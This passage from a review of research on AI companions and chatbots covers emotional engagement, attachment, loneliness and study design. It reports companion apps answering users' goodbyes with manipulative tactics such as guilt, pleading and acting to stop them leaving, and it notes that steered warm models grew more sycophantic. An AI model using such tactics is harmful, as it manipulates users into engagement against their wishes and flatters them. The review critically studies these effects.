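Measuring what people do avoids some problems with questionnaires. People may rate an agent kindly out of politeness, but they are less likely to talk to it for an hour for that reason. Usage logs also cover people who ignore surveys. Engagement matters in its own right, because an agent can't comfort people who have stopped using it. If researchers randomly assign people to two agents and one group returns more often, the agent probably caused the difference.

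The harder task is to work out why people behaved as they did. Each common measure has other possible explanations:

| Behaviour | Possible meaning | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth turn-taking | Coordination | Faster software, simpler questions or practice with the system |
| Matching words or movements | Rapport | A shared topic, chance or an agent that copies the user |
| Disclosing personal matters | Trust or closeness | Direct questions, anonymity or an urgent problem |
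| Long sessions | Absorption | Confusion, slow replies or an unfinished task |
| Return visits | Liking or reliance | Habit, reminders, payment or a problem that remains unsolved |
| Continuing without pay | Enjoyment | Curiosity, politeness, anger or having nothing else to do |

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations. To check whether two people match each other's movements more than chance would predict, researchers can pair a recording of one person with a recording of the other from a different moment in the conversation and see whether the matching disappears. If an agent mirrors users, its copying alone would produce a high score, so researchers also have to measure whether users move towards the agent's style. For disclosure, *From Small Talk to Rapport* distinguishes answers to a robot's questions from remarks that people made without prompting. A user who volunteers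 that she is lonely gives better evidence of trust than one who says so when asked.

A lack of return visits is also ambiguous. The user may have disliked the agent, or it may have helped her so much that she no longer needs it.

### Emotional cues in ChatGPT conversations

Companies can measure engagement on a much larger scale than laboratories can. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed over 3 million conversations for emotional cues without having people read them.

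The researchers used 25 classifiers, each of which gives a language model part of a conversation and a question about it, such as whether the assistant calls the user by a pet name. The model answers yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers check for themes such as loneliness and dependence. If a relevant theme is present, narrower classifiers check for specific cues, such as affection from the user or neediness from the assistant. One example of affectionate language is "Thank you for being here", though some people might write that out of politeness.

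Flagging a whole conversation because one message contains a cue can also exaggerate emotion in long conversations. Phang and colleagues used this method for the randomised trial in the same project, checking each message separately. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages, independently of each other, would flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones even if none contained the cue. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and adjust for it in an additional analysis. For the platform logs, they judged each conversation as a whole.

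Each day, the researchers identified the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. From these heavy users, they examined about 6,000 who spoke mostly English. Even in this group, most users rarely or never showed any given cue, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users for each classifier. A few people showed them in more than half of their conversations, a pattern that would not be visible in an average across all users.

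A survey with 4,076 responses found only small differences between heavy users and a random sample of other voice users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The respondents may not be typical, because the survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices.

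For about 400 people, Phang and colleagues had both survey answers and conversations that classifiers had labelled for emotional cues. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend expressed more affection and sought more support in their conversations. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real, but it doesn't show why these people came to see ChatGPT as a friend. Heavy use may make people attached, attached people may use ChatGPT more, or something else, such as a divorce, may cause both. Over time, emotional cues stayed level or became less common for most people, but became more common for some. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused the increases.

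Conversation logs can be misleading about whether voice makes people more emotional. When Phang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice had this effect, and the assistant's messages contained more emotional cues in text than in voice. Yet in a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. The researchers suggest that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

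### Staying after saying goodbye

Random assignment can show that an agent increased engagement, but not that users enjoyed it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and two colleagues first examined how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. On each of six apps, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

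In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to goodbyes were emotionally manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no such replies, and including it lowers the overall figure to about 31%. In three sets of real chats, only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations included a goodbye, so most gave the app no opportunity to reply this way.

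The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and send a goodbye message. Each person received one of six replies and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid a bonus for extra time but didn't mention it beforehand, so people had no financial reason to stay. The table shows how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the apps and what people did after receiving it in the experiment.

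| Reply to the goodbye | Share in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Acting as if to stop the user physically | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Suggesting that it is too soon to leave | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |

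The experiment did not test a sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, which made up the remaining 3% or so. Some replies used more than one tactic. All five tested tactics increased the number of messages and the time people stayed. The 14-fold increase that the researchers highlight comes from the hint, "before you go, I want to say one more thing." The ratio is so large partly because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost no messages. In absolute terms, the hint added between three and four messages and a little over 80 seconds.

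Many people who kept writing were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, and 75% of these people said again that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, and some of them reassured the chatbot. Everyone in this sample who had received the hint showed curiosity, typically by asking what the chatbot wanted to say. The attempt to physically stop people from leaving provoked the most negative reactions, at 33%.

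Mediation analysis linked anger to more messages and words but not to more time, which fits short, irritated replies. It linked curiosity to the increases after the hint but found no significant role for enjoyment or guilt. These links rest partly on correlations between what people reported and what they did, as does De Freitas and colleagues' earlier analysis of feeling heard.

A follow-up experiment with 1,160 people provides stronger evidence because it compared randomly assigned groups directly. After a 15-minute conversation, people who received the hint rated their curiosity at 67.7 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for those who received a neutral farewell. Their ratings of how enjoyable it would be to continue were almost the same, at 56.8 and 57.7. Results after a five-minute conversation were similar. The hint therefore made people stay longer without making them expect to enjoy staying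 more. But people gave these ratings only after the conversation ended, so a disappointing answer to "one more thing" may have affected how they remembered feeling.

A tactic that increases engagement now can also reduce it later. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and imagined that they were using the app. Their intention to stop using it averaged 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 43 after the hint, and 74 after the attempt to physically stop the user. A company that counted only messages sent after a goodbye would rate both tactics as successes, even though the second might drive users away.

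## Weeks of use: mood, attachment and reliance

A single session can show whether an agent keeps people talking, but finding out whether they come to miss it takes longer. Kirk and colleagues followed 2,028 UK adults for four weeks and measured how much they enjoyed their conversations and how much they wanted more.

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure a person gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but wanting can persist after liking fades, as when a smoker craves cigarettes he no longer enjoys. If this happened with an agent, a user would keep returning to conversations she enjoyed less and less, and a company that counted only her visits would assume she was satisfied.

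### Setting the dose of warmth

Kirk and colleagues varied how much the language model Llama-3.1-70B acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. At the warm end, it joked, claimed to have feelings and life experiences, told users about itself and showed interest in their lives. At the cold end, it was formal and impersonal. The warm behaviors go beyond empathy, because an agent can respond well to a user's sadness without claiming to have feelings or experiences of its own. The results therefore apply best to agents that act like companions.

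The researchers controlled this behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple λ of a vector v to the model's activations. A λ of 0 leaves the model unchanged, +1 adds v and −1 subtracts it. To find v, they used nearly 16,000 training examples, each of which paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding reply more likely.

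Written instructions can also make a model warm, but users can undo them. In simulated conversations, the user asked the model midway to change its style, such as to "act more like a tool". Models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25. In a month-long trial, participants who talked a cold agent into being friendly would in effect have moved themselves into another group.

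A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. Its sycophancy score also rose, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, though the main trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. People who got a warmer agent probably also got a more sycophantic one, as with the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm.

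The main trial randomly assigned each participant to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people per dose. It also randomized whether they talked about emotional topics, such as health and relationships, or debated UK policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. Of those who started, 91% were still taking part in the final session.

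Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so differences between the studies are weaker evidence than differences within them.

The researchers paid participants to attend on a fixed schedule, so the trial can show how an agent's warmth changes what people feel and say they want, but not whether it makes them use the agent more often.

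### Mood and liking over twenty sessions

The roughly 1,000 participants who discussed emotional topics rated their valence and arousal before and after each conversation. After adjusting for mood beforehand, Kirk and colleagues found that people felt 2.53 points more positive on a 100-point scale after talking to a warm version (λ above 0) than to a cold one (λ below 0), with a 95% confidence interval of 1.37 to 3.69.

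This is better evidence that warmth itself affects mood than any of the single-conversation experiments provide. Both groups talked to the same underlying model about the same range of topics, and each person used only one version, so participants would have found it hard to guess what was being compared. But the effect is small, with a d of about 0.13 if mood ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points. Part of it may also reflect harm from unusual coldness, so switching from an ordinary assistant to a warmer one would probably improve mood less.

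The benefit also seemed to fade. Mood after conversations declined by 0.12 points per session with the warm versions and by 0.04 with the cold ones. At those rates, the gap would shrink from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the twentieth. Only the decline with the warm versions was statistically significant, but that does not show that the two trends differ, so the fading is less certain than the average benefit.

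Over the month, participants rated the warm versions 7.40 points more engaging and 5.44 points more likeable than the cold ones, but no more helpful. The gap in engagingness shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the last. Just under half of this narrowing came from participants growing bored with the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. Companies that train models on people's first impressions would therefore overestimate how much users will value warmth a month later.

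Liking peaked at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and fell at λ = 1, perhaps because a program that claims a full emotional life makes people uneasy. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at λ = 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already approaching the level people liked most.

### Separation distress and reliance

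Once a week, participants used a 100-point scale to rate how much they agreed with statements about the agent. At the end of the month, they also rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future.

| Measure | What participants rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.34 |
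| Reliance | Wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions; having used its information or advice | +2.71 |
| Self-disclosure | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Future companionship | Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | +5.83 |

All five differences were statistically significant, but those for reliance (p = 0.042) and self-disclosure (p = 0.040) only narrowly met the threshold. Warmth also moved people's ratings of the agent 14.48 points from "more like a tool" towards "more like a friend", although the average rating was still closer to "tool". The model's memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, so restricting memory may do less to prevent attachment than regulators might hope.

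People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, a difference about three times as large as the effect of warmth. However, the reliance score combines emotional reliance with acting on advice. Someone who discusses poor sleep may receive a tip and try it, but a debate about rail fares offers little to act on. A higher score could therefore mean that the agent was useful, and it does not show that a person would struggle without it.

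Separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points per week over the month, and it rose faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the final week. People were responding to a statement about feeling sad that their conversations were "finished this week", and in the last week the conversations ended for good. Scores may have risen because the loss was larger, even if attachment had not grown. This makes the upward trend hard to interpret, but it does not undermine the comparison between warm and cold agents, since both groups faced the same ending.

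Participants' separation distress grew while their sense of being understood fell by 1.70 points per week. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with healthy human relationships, in which novelty wears off but understanding deepens.

To check these ratings against behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their agent or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. The 44% who said goodbye reported more separation distress than the others (65.6 compared with 35.9), so the choice reflects something that the ratings also measure.

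The share of users who said goodbye does not confirm that warmth increased attachment. It was highest at moderate warmth but also high with the coldest agent, and the overall difference between warm and cold versions was not significant. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest agent, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other levels of warmth. Some of them may have hoped for a friendlier ending.

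People were also more likely to say goodbye after a month than after a single session. The odds ratio of 2.02 implies a rate of roughly 28% after one session. Attachment could explain the increase, but people may also have felt that it was more polite to say goodbye after twenty conversations than after one.

### Does the "dependency" label fit?

An average can hide people whose liking and wanting moved in opposite directions. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated two slopes for each person, one for how liking changed over the month and one for how separation distress changed. They then sorted people by the direction of each slope:

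| | Separation distress rising | Separation distress falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rising** | Aligned engagement, 45.2% | Satiation, 13.8% |
| **Liking falling** | Dependency, 23.0% | Aligned disengagement, 18.1% |

The dependency profile was more common with the warm versions. The researchers expressed the difference as a "number needed to harm", which in medicine is how many people must receive a treatment for one more of them to suffer a harm:

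number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with warm agent − risk with cold agent)

The result was 23, which corresponds to a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. With the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm agent fitted the profile, compared with 21% of those with a cold one. The result was 11 when comparing people who had both a warm agent and emotional topics with those who had a cold agent and political topics.

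The figure of 23 is uncertain. It comes from a one-sided test (p = 0.025), which can detect only an increase. A conventional two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly one extra case per 11 or 12 people to none.

The label "wanting more" is a bigger problem than the uncertainty. Because the profile uses only the direction of each slope, it includes someone whose liking falls from 80 to 79 while her sadness at the end of the week rises from 10 to 12, but leaves out someone whose sadness stays at 90 all month. The method also pulls each person's estimated slope towards the average, and average separation distress was rising, partly because of the final week. The profile may therefore include many people on very little evidence from their own data.

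People also liked the warm versions much more at the start, so their ratings of these versions had more room to drop and could do so while staying above those of the cold versions, as the average ratings of engagingness did. A user whose ratings drop this way fits half of the dependency profile, even though she enjoys her conversations more than most people with a cold agent do. Some of the difference in risk may therefore reflect the earlier finding that novelty wears off.

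The researchers also did not observe the harm that "number needed to harm" implies. They did not measure whether people lost control of their use, neglected their friends or kept going despite bad consequences. "Declining enjoyment with rising sadness at parting" would be a more accurate name for the profile. It could still be an early sign of dependence, and following these people after the trial would have shown whether it was.

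### No gain in health after a month

Pleasant conversations with warm agents did not appear to improve people's psychological health over a month. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection into scores for emotional and social health. People with warm and cold agents differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average benefits or harms of warmth.

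Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so these results do not rule out an effect of talking to one at all. The people who had only one session provide a rough comparison. After a month, people who had emotional conversations had about the same emotional health as this group (a difference of 0.01), while those who had political conversations had emotional health 0.09 standard deviations better. The published confidence interval for that second figure, 0.08 to 0.25, probably contains a misprint, because the estimate is very close to its lower end.

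In the four-week trial, which assigned topics at random, emotional conversations led to very slightly worse emotional health than political ones (−0.06). Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something better, rather than harming them directly. Dwelling on problems every day might also cancel out some of the comfort the conversations provide.

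The lack of lasting benefit fits De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, in which relief from loneliness did not build up. A two- or three-point improvement after a ten-minute conversation may be too small and brief to change how someone feels over a month.

### Heavy use in the ChatGPT trial

The ChatGPT voice trial (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025) also lasted four weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) summarises its design and results. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

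Across all nine groups, people became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so these changes are only weak evidence of ChatGPT's effects. Both might have happened that month without it.

People who spent longer with the chatbot reported more loneliness, less socialising, more emotional dependence and more problematic use. The experiment randomly assigned how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about, but participants chose how long to continue beyond the first five minutes. The result is therefore a correlation, although news reports often cite it as evidence of harm.

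Heavy users could end the month lonelier than light users even if ChatGPT has no effect on loneliness. For example, a few participants might split up with their partners during the trial, become lonelier, see fewer friends and talk to the chatbot for half an hour a day. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't correct for this, because these people weren't lonely then. The associations were also small, with coefficients between −0.06 and 0.03. Heavy use could still do harm, but to find out, researchers would have to assign the amount of use as well as the type.

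### Compared with a stranger or a word game

Two experiments included people who used no chatbot. UBC Psychology describes one, a two-week trial in which first-year students texted another student, chatted with a supportive chatbot named Sam or kept a one-sentence journal. Li (2025) states in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* that the team registered the study in advance, which limits researchers' freedom to choose favourable analyses afterwards.

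Chatting with Sam eased negative mood, but only the students who had texted another student were less lonely after two weeks, and Sam was no more effective than the journal. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathy can't explain the difference. The amount of contact doesn't seem to explain it either, since students exchanged about eight to ten messages on average with either partner, according to Gizmodo's *Lonely people are better off texting strangers than messaging a chatbot*.

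The researchers suggest that people need to give support as well as receive it. Students were more likely to respond with empathy when they were texting a person. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary whether students could give support. A simpler explanation is that students might meet a fellow first-year in person, and having one more acquaintance at a new university could reduce loneliness even if the messages did nothing.

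Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to use the companion chatbot Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

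Replika users reported a stronger desire for social contact after one week (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks (1.94 compared with 1.49), but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect with others. But participants were asked whether they wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so a higher score could equally mean an unmet need.

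Four weeks after the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they had carried on. Of those who replied, 62% had continued with the word games (40 of 65) but only 22% with Replika (14 of 65). For most people, then, three weeks of daily contact with a companion chatbot created a weaker habit than word games did. The result is also a reason for caution about Kirk and colleagues' finding that warmth increased people's intention to seek AI companionship, because intentions often don't turn into behaviour. Still, most participants had not gone looking for a companion, and an average reveals little about the few who became attached. Six of the 14 who continued with Replika were still using it.

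### A year of surveys

Experiments rarely last more than a month, so evidence about longer periods comes from people who chose whether to use a chatbot. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months. Participants answered four surveys about their chatbot use and loneliness, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

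Repeated surveys can help show whether isolation leads to chatbot use or chatbot use leads to isolation, by testing whether each predicts the other months later. Folk and Dunn found that isolation and chatbot use each predicted the other when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, they found that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

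Dunn's explanation is that social connection is a fairly stable part of how people see themselves and so changes slowly. The result for emotional isolation may also be due to chance, since the analyses were exploratory and one of the two measures did not support it.

Even a reliable pattern would not establish the cause. A woman whose closest friend moves away in January might start talking to a chatbot immediately but not feel the full effect of the loss until May. Her chatbot use would come before her isolation without causing it. Folk and Dunn themselves urge caution about strong conclusions.

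Using Sam did not make students lonelier than keeping a journal did, and using Replika did not make people lonelier than playing word games did. But both experiments lasted three weeks or less, so they can't rule out harm that develops slowly over a year.

### Users of companion apps

People who seek out companion apps may differ from those who try one for a study. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the first group in *The Rise of AI Companions*. Their sample consisted of over 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, according to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that wellbeing was lower among users who had limited social networks and sought emotional support from their companions.

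People with few friends who need emotional support are likely to have lower wellbeing whether or not they use an app, so the companions may not have caused the problem, although both headlines suggest they did. The paper's subtitle changed from "How Human-Chatbot Relationships Influence Well-Being" in an early version to the more careful "Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being" in the 2026 revision.

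Sudden changes to an agent provide a different kind of evidence, because users do not choose when they happen. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) describes how De Freitas and his team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it colder than the previous model.

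| Reddit forum | Negative posts before | Negative posts after |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% |

Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common, and some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts about such losses, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

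Given the timing, the updates very likely caused the reaction. But the posts don't show how common such grief is among users, because upset people have more reason to post than contented ones. The share of negative posts can double without any change in how most users feel. Some of the anger may also have come from customers who had lost a feature they paid for. The stronger reaction on the Replika forum fits the app's focus on intimacy, but Replika's change was also abrupt, whereas OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance.

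These cases show that attachment can expose users to harm from a company's decisions. A person may benefit from a companion for a year and then suddenly lose it because a regulator complains or the company changes the model. Trials that follow people only while they use the companion would miss this harm.

### Attachment, dependence and addiction

Researchers use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for overlapping feelings and behaviours, but the terms have different meanings. In attachment theory, a person turns to an attachment figure for comfort in distress and uses the relationship as a secure base. Most attachments are healthy. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* defines emotional dependence in human relationships as excessive reliance that may involve compulsive behaviour and displace other sources of support. Addiction adds features such as loss of control, withdrawal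 and a need for increasing amounts.

Some researchers believe that chatbot users already show signs of behavioural addiction. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes an analysis that found all six components of behavioural addiction across 318 Reddit posts by teenagers, including withdrawal (feeling sad or anxious without the chatbot) and conflict (wanting to continue while feeling bad about it). PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports similar symptoms in 334 posts and comments, some from people who had tried to quit and failed.

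These accounts should be taken seriously because they describe people who wanted to stop but couldn't, which is much closer to addiction than anything Kirk and colleagues measured. But the researchers chose posts for their relevance to the problem, so the posts can't show how common it is. All six components appeared across hundreds of posts, but not necessarily in any one person. And nobody examined the writers to see how badly their lives were affected or whether something else, such as depression, explained their symptoms.

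*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, concludes that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependence on companion AI as a clinical disorder. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares users' reactions to Replika's update with withdrawal, but accepts that the pattern may not be clinically diagnosable. The comparison is debatable, because a person can grieve the loss of someone they valued, such as a friend who emigrates, without being addicted to them.

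Much of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI. Only three measured it as an emotional relationship, while the other five used frameworks from addiction research even though they were studying attachment. Affection for a chatbot can register as mild addiction on a questionnaire based on addiction symptoms, because an item like "I think about it during the day" could apply to a gambler or to someone with a new friend.

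A scale of emotional dependence should therefore measure more than fondness or hours of use. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in managing emotions. The signs of dependence are how strongly someone relies on the conversations to cope with distress and whether they can still control their use. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* likewise warns against treating intensive use as a disorder in itself.

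Distinguishing attachment from dependence can change a study's conclusion. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues with 149 people. Participants encouraged to use a chatbot socially and emotionally became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. They also reported that they increasingly liked spending time with other people. A study that measured only attachment might have described the same people as at risk.

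By these standards, Kirk and colleagues have good evidence that a warm agent makes people somewhat sadder when conversations end, which resembles one part of attachment. They did not test whether people turned to the agent in distress when no session was due. Because participants were paid to talk to it on a daily schedule, the study also couldn't show whether they had lost control of their use. The evidence therefore doesn't establish dependence or addiction in most users, though the Reddit accounts suggest that a minority of unknown size have serious trouble stopping.

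### Who may be more vulnerable

Loneliness is the most obvious candidate. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* lists it as a consistent correlate of problematic use in the studies that treated dependence as an emotional relationship. Social anxiety and an anxious attachment style were each linked to problematic use in one of these studies. As with heavy use, lonely people may be more easily harmed by chatbots, or they may simply use them a lot.

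An experiment can do better by checking whether a chatbot affects some people more than others. Guingrich and Graziano divided their Replika users into a more vulnerable group of 31, who had more loneliness and mental health problems and lower self-esteem, and a less vulnerable group of 47. The more vulnerable group did not report a greater impact on their social lives. But with groups this small, the study could have detected only a large difference, and people with severe problems may not volunteer for a three-week study with interviews.

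People who see a chatbot as humanlike might also respond more strongly to it. In the same experiment, participants who wanted more social contact at the start tended to attribute more feelings and awareness to Replika (a correlation of 0.40), and those who attributed more of these qualities to it tended to report a greater effect on their relationships (0.52). Guingrich and Graziano call this a possible cause for concern, but the reported effect was mostly positive. It also did not appear on the separate social health questionnaire, so it may reflect people's beliefs about Replika more than any actual benefit. The link also appeared, though more weakly, among people who played word games (0.33), which suggests that some participants gave high ratings to everything.

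Accounts on Reddit raise particular concern about teenagers, but the trials above recruited adults. Researchers also rarely see the conversations in which harm might develop, because these are usually private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that studies court documents and simulated users instead. Court cases can show how an attachment turned dangerous, but they include only the worst outcomes, so researchers can't use them to tell how many similar users came to no harm.

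The people most at risk might also have the most to gain. According to the paper on the student trial, first-year students have many chances to meet people, so a chatbot has strong competition. For an isolated older person, the realistic alternative to an agent could be an evening without any conversation. None of these trials tested whether a month with an agent would help such a person, or whether they would find it harder to stop than the students did.

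## Designing a study that could detect a real change

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth included much more than empathy. A narrower study could test whether responding to a user's emotion changes how that user feels. Participants could type for ten minutes about something that is really bothering them. The main outcome would be their rating of valence on a 100-point scale shortly afterwards.

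### Four groups

A study without a comparison group can't show that a chatbot caused an improvement, however large the improvement is. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used a mental health chatbot. Their depression scores improved by 0.93 standard deviations within ten weeks. But everyone used the chatbot, so regression to the mean could explain some of the improvement.

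A weak comparison group is only a little better than none. In *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) warn that trials often compare a highly engaging chatbot with something much duller, such as minimal educational material. They suggest that a control may need to match the chatbot in time, attention, appearance and interactivity. No single control can separate all the possible causes, so this study would randomly assign people to four groups. The group averages are invented.

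| Group | What participants get | Average mood afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive agent | Warm replies to their own emotions | 58 |
| Yoked agent | Equally warm remarks written for someone else | 55 |
| Neutral agent | Equally long and helpful replies that don't address feelings | 54 |
| Journal | Ten minutes of writing about the same problem | 52 |

With these numbers, responsiveness adds 3 points (58 − 55), warmth adds 1 (55 − 54) and talking to an agent rather than writing alone adds 2 (54 − 52). Researchers who compared only the responsive agent with the journal would find a benefit of 6 points and might credit all of it to empathy.

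The neutral agent is hard to build because empathetic replies tend to differ from others in many ways. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, had coders assess chatbot and physician replies to medical questions without knowing who wrote them. The chatbot's replies contained more validation of feelings (d = 0.79), but they also contained more biomedical information (d = 1.28) and seemed much less rushed (d = 1.82). Any of these differences could have made readers prefer the chatbot's replies.

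One solution is to write the neutral reply first and then have a model add warmth. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) did this so that the warm and neutral answers would differ only in style. However, its warm answers opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis, which show enthusiasm but don't respond to the user's emotions. In the study proposed here, both agents could restate the facts ("Your manager criticised the report in front of the team") and offer the same advice. The responsive agent would add a sentence about how the user seems to feel, while the neutral one would add a factual sentence of the same length. Raters who don't know the purpose of the study should then check that the replies are equally helpful and accurate.

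### Warm words written for someone else

In a yoked design, each participant in one group receives the responses recorded for a partner in another group. Gratch and colleagues used this method to produce their mistimed nods. Because they played some recordings to several people, they had to select speakers at random to form one-to-one pairs, leaving only 12 pairs for their main test of timing. A new study should give each recording to exactly one person. The program also restarted a recording when the speaker's story outlasted it, and participants would quickly notice if a chatbot repeated its sympathy in this way.

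The yoked agent could write its own factual sentences and advice, and take only the emotional sentence from the partner's conversation. If it replayed whole messages, a user worried about an exam could get advice about a landlord. Researchers would have to remove sentences with personal details to keep the conversation believable and protect the partner's privacy.

Borrowed sympathy can also name the wrong emotion. An angry user who reads "It makes sense that you feel so sad" may feel worse than if the agent had ignored her feelings. The gap between the responsive and yoked agents would then include the harm of being misread. The neutral group helps to detect this harm, because if the yoked group ends up feeling worse than the neutral group, it has probably been harmed. Pairing users with similar emotions would reduce the harm, but it would also make the borrowed sentences fit better and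 so shrink the difference the study is trying to measure.

Writing about a problem can help by itself, so the journal group may improve without an agent. For this reason, *Therapist-supported versus self-guided digital CBT for chronic pain with neurodevelopmental traits* had its control group report the day of the week and the weather instead of keeping a pain diary. A journal is still the right comparison for measuring what an agent adds to self-expression. Testing whether ten minutes with an agent is better than nothing would require a fifth group with a task like the weather report.

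Researchers should also check that the groups really had different experiences. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial in which 43.1% of conversations in the group assigned personal topics involved emotional support, compared with 9.6% in the group free to discuss anything. Suppose such conversations improve mood by 0.3 standard deviations and others have no effect. The difference between these two groups would be only 0.10:

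(0.431 − 0.096) × 0.3 ≈ 0.10

### Crossing the replies with what users are told

People's expectations can change their ratings even when the agent behaves the same way. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), a person secretly operated the agent without knowing how the researchers had described it to each participant. The descriptions changed how people evaluated the agent, although an analysis of word categories found no significant differences between the conversations. People also wrote more to an agent described as warm (101 words compared with 82).

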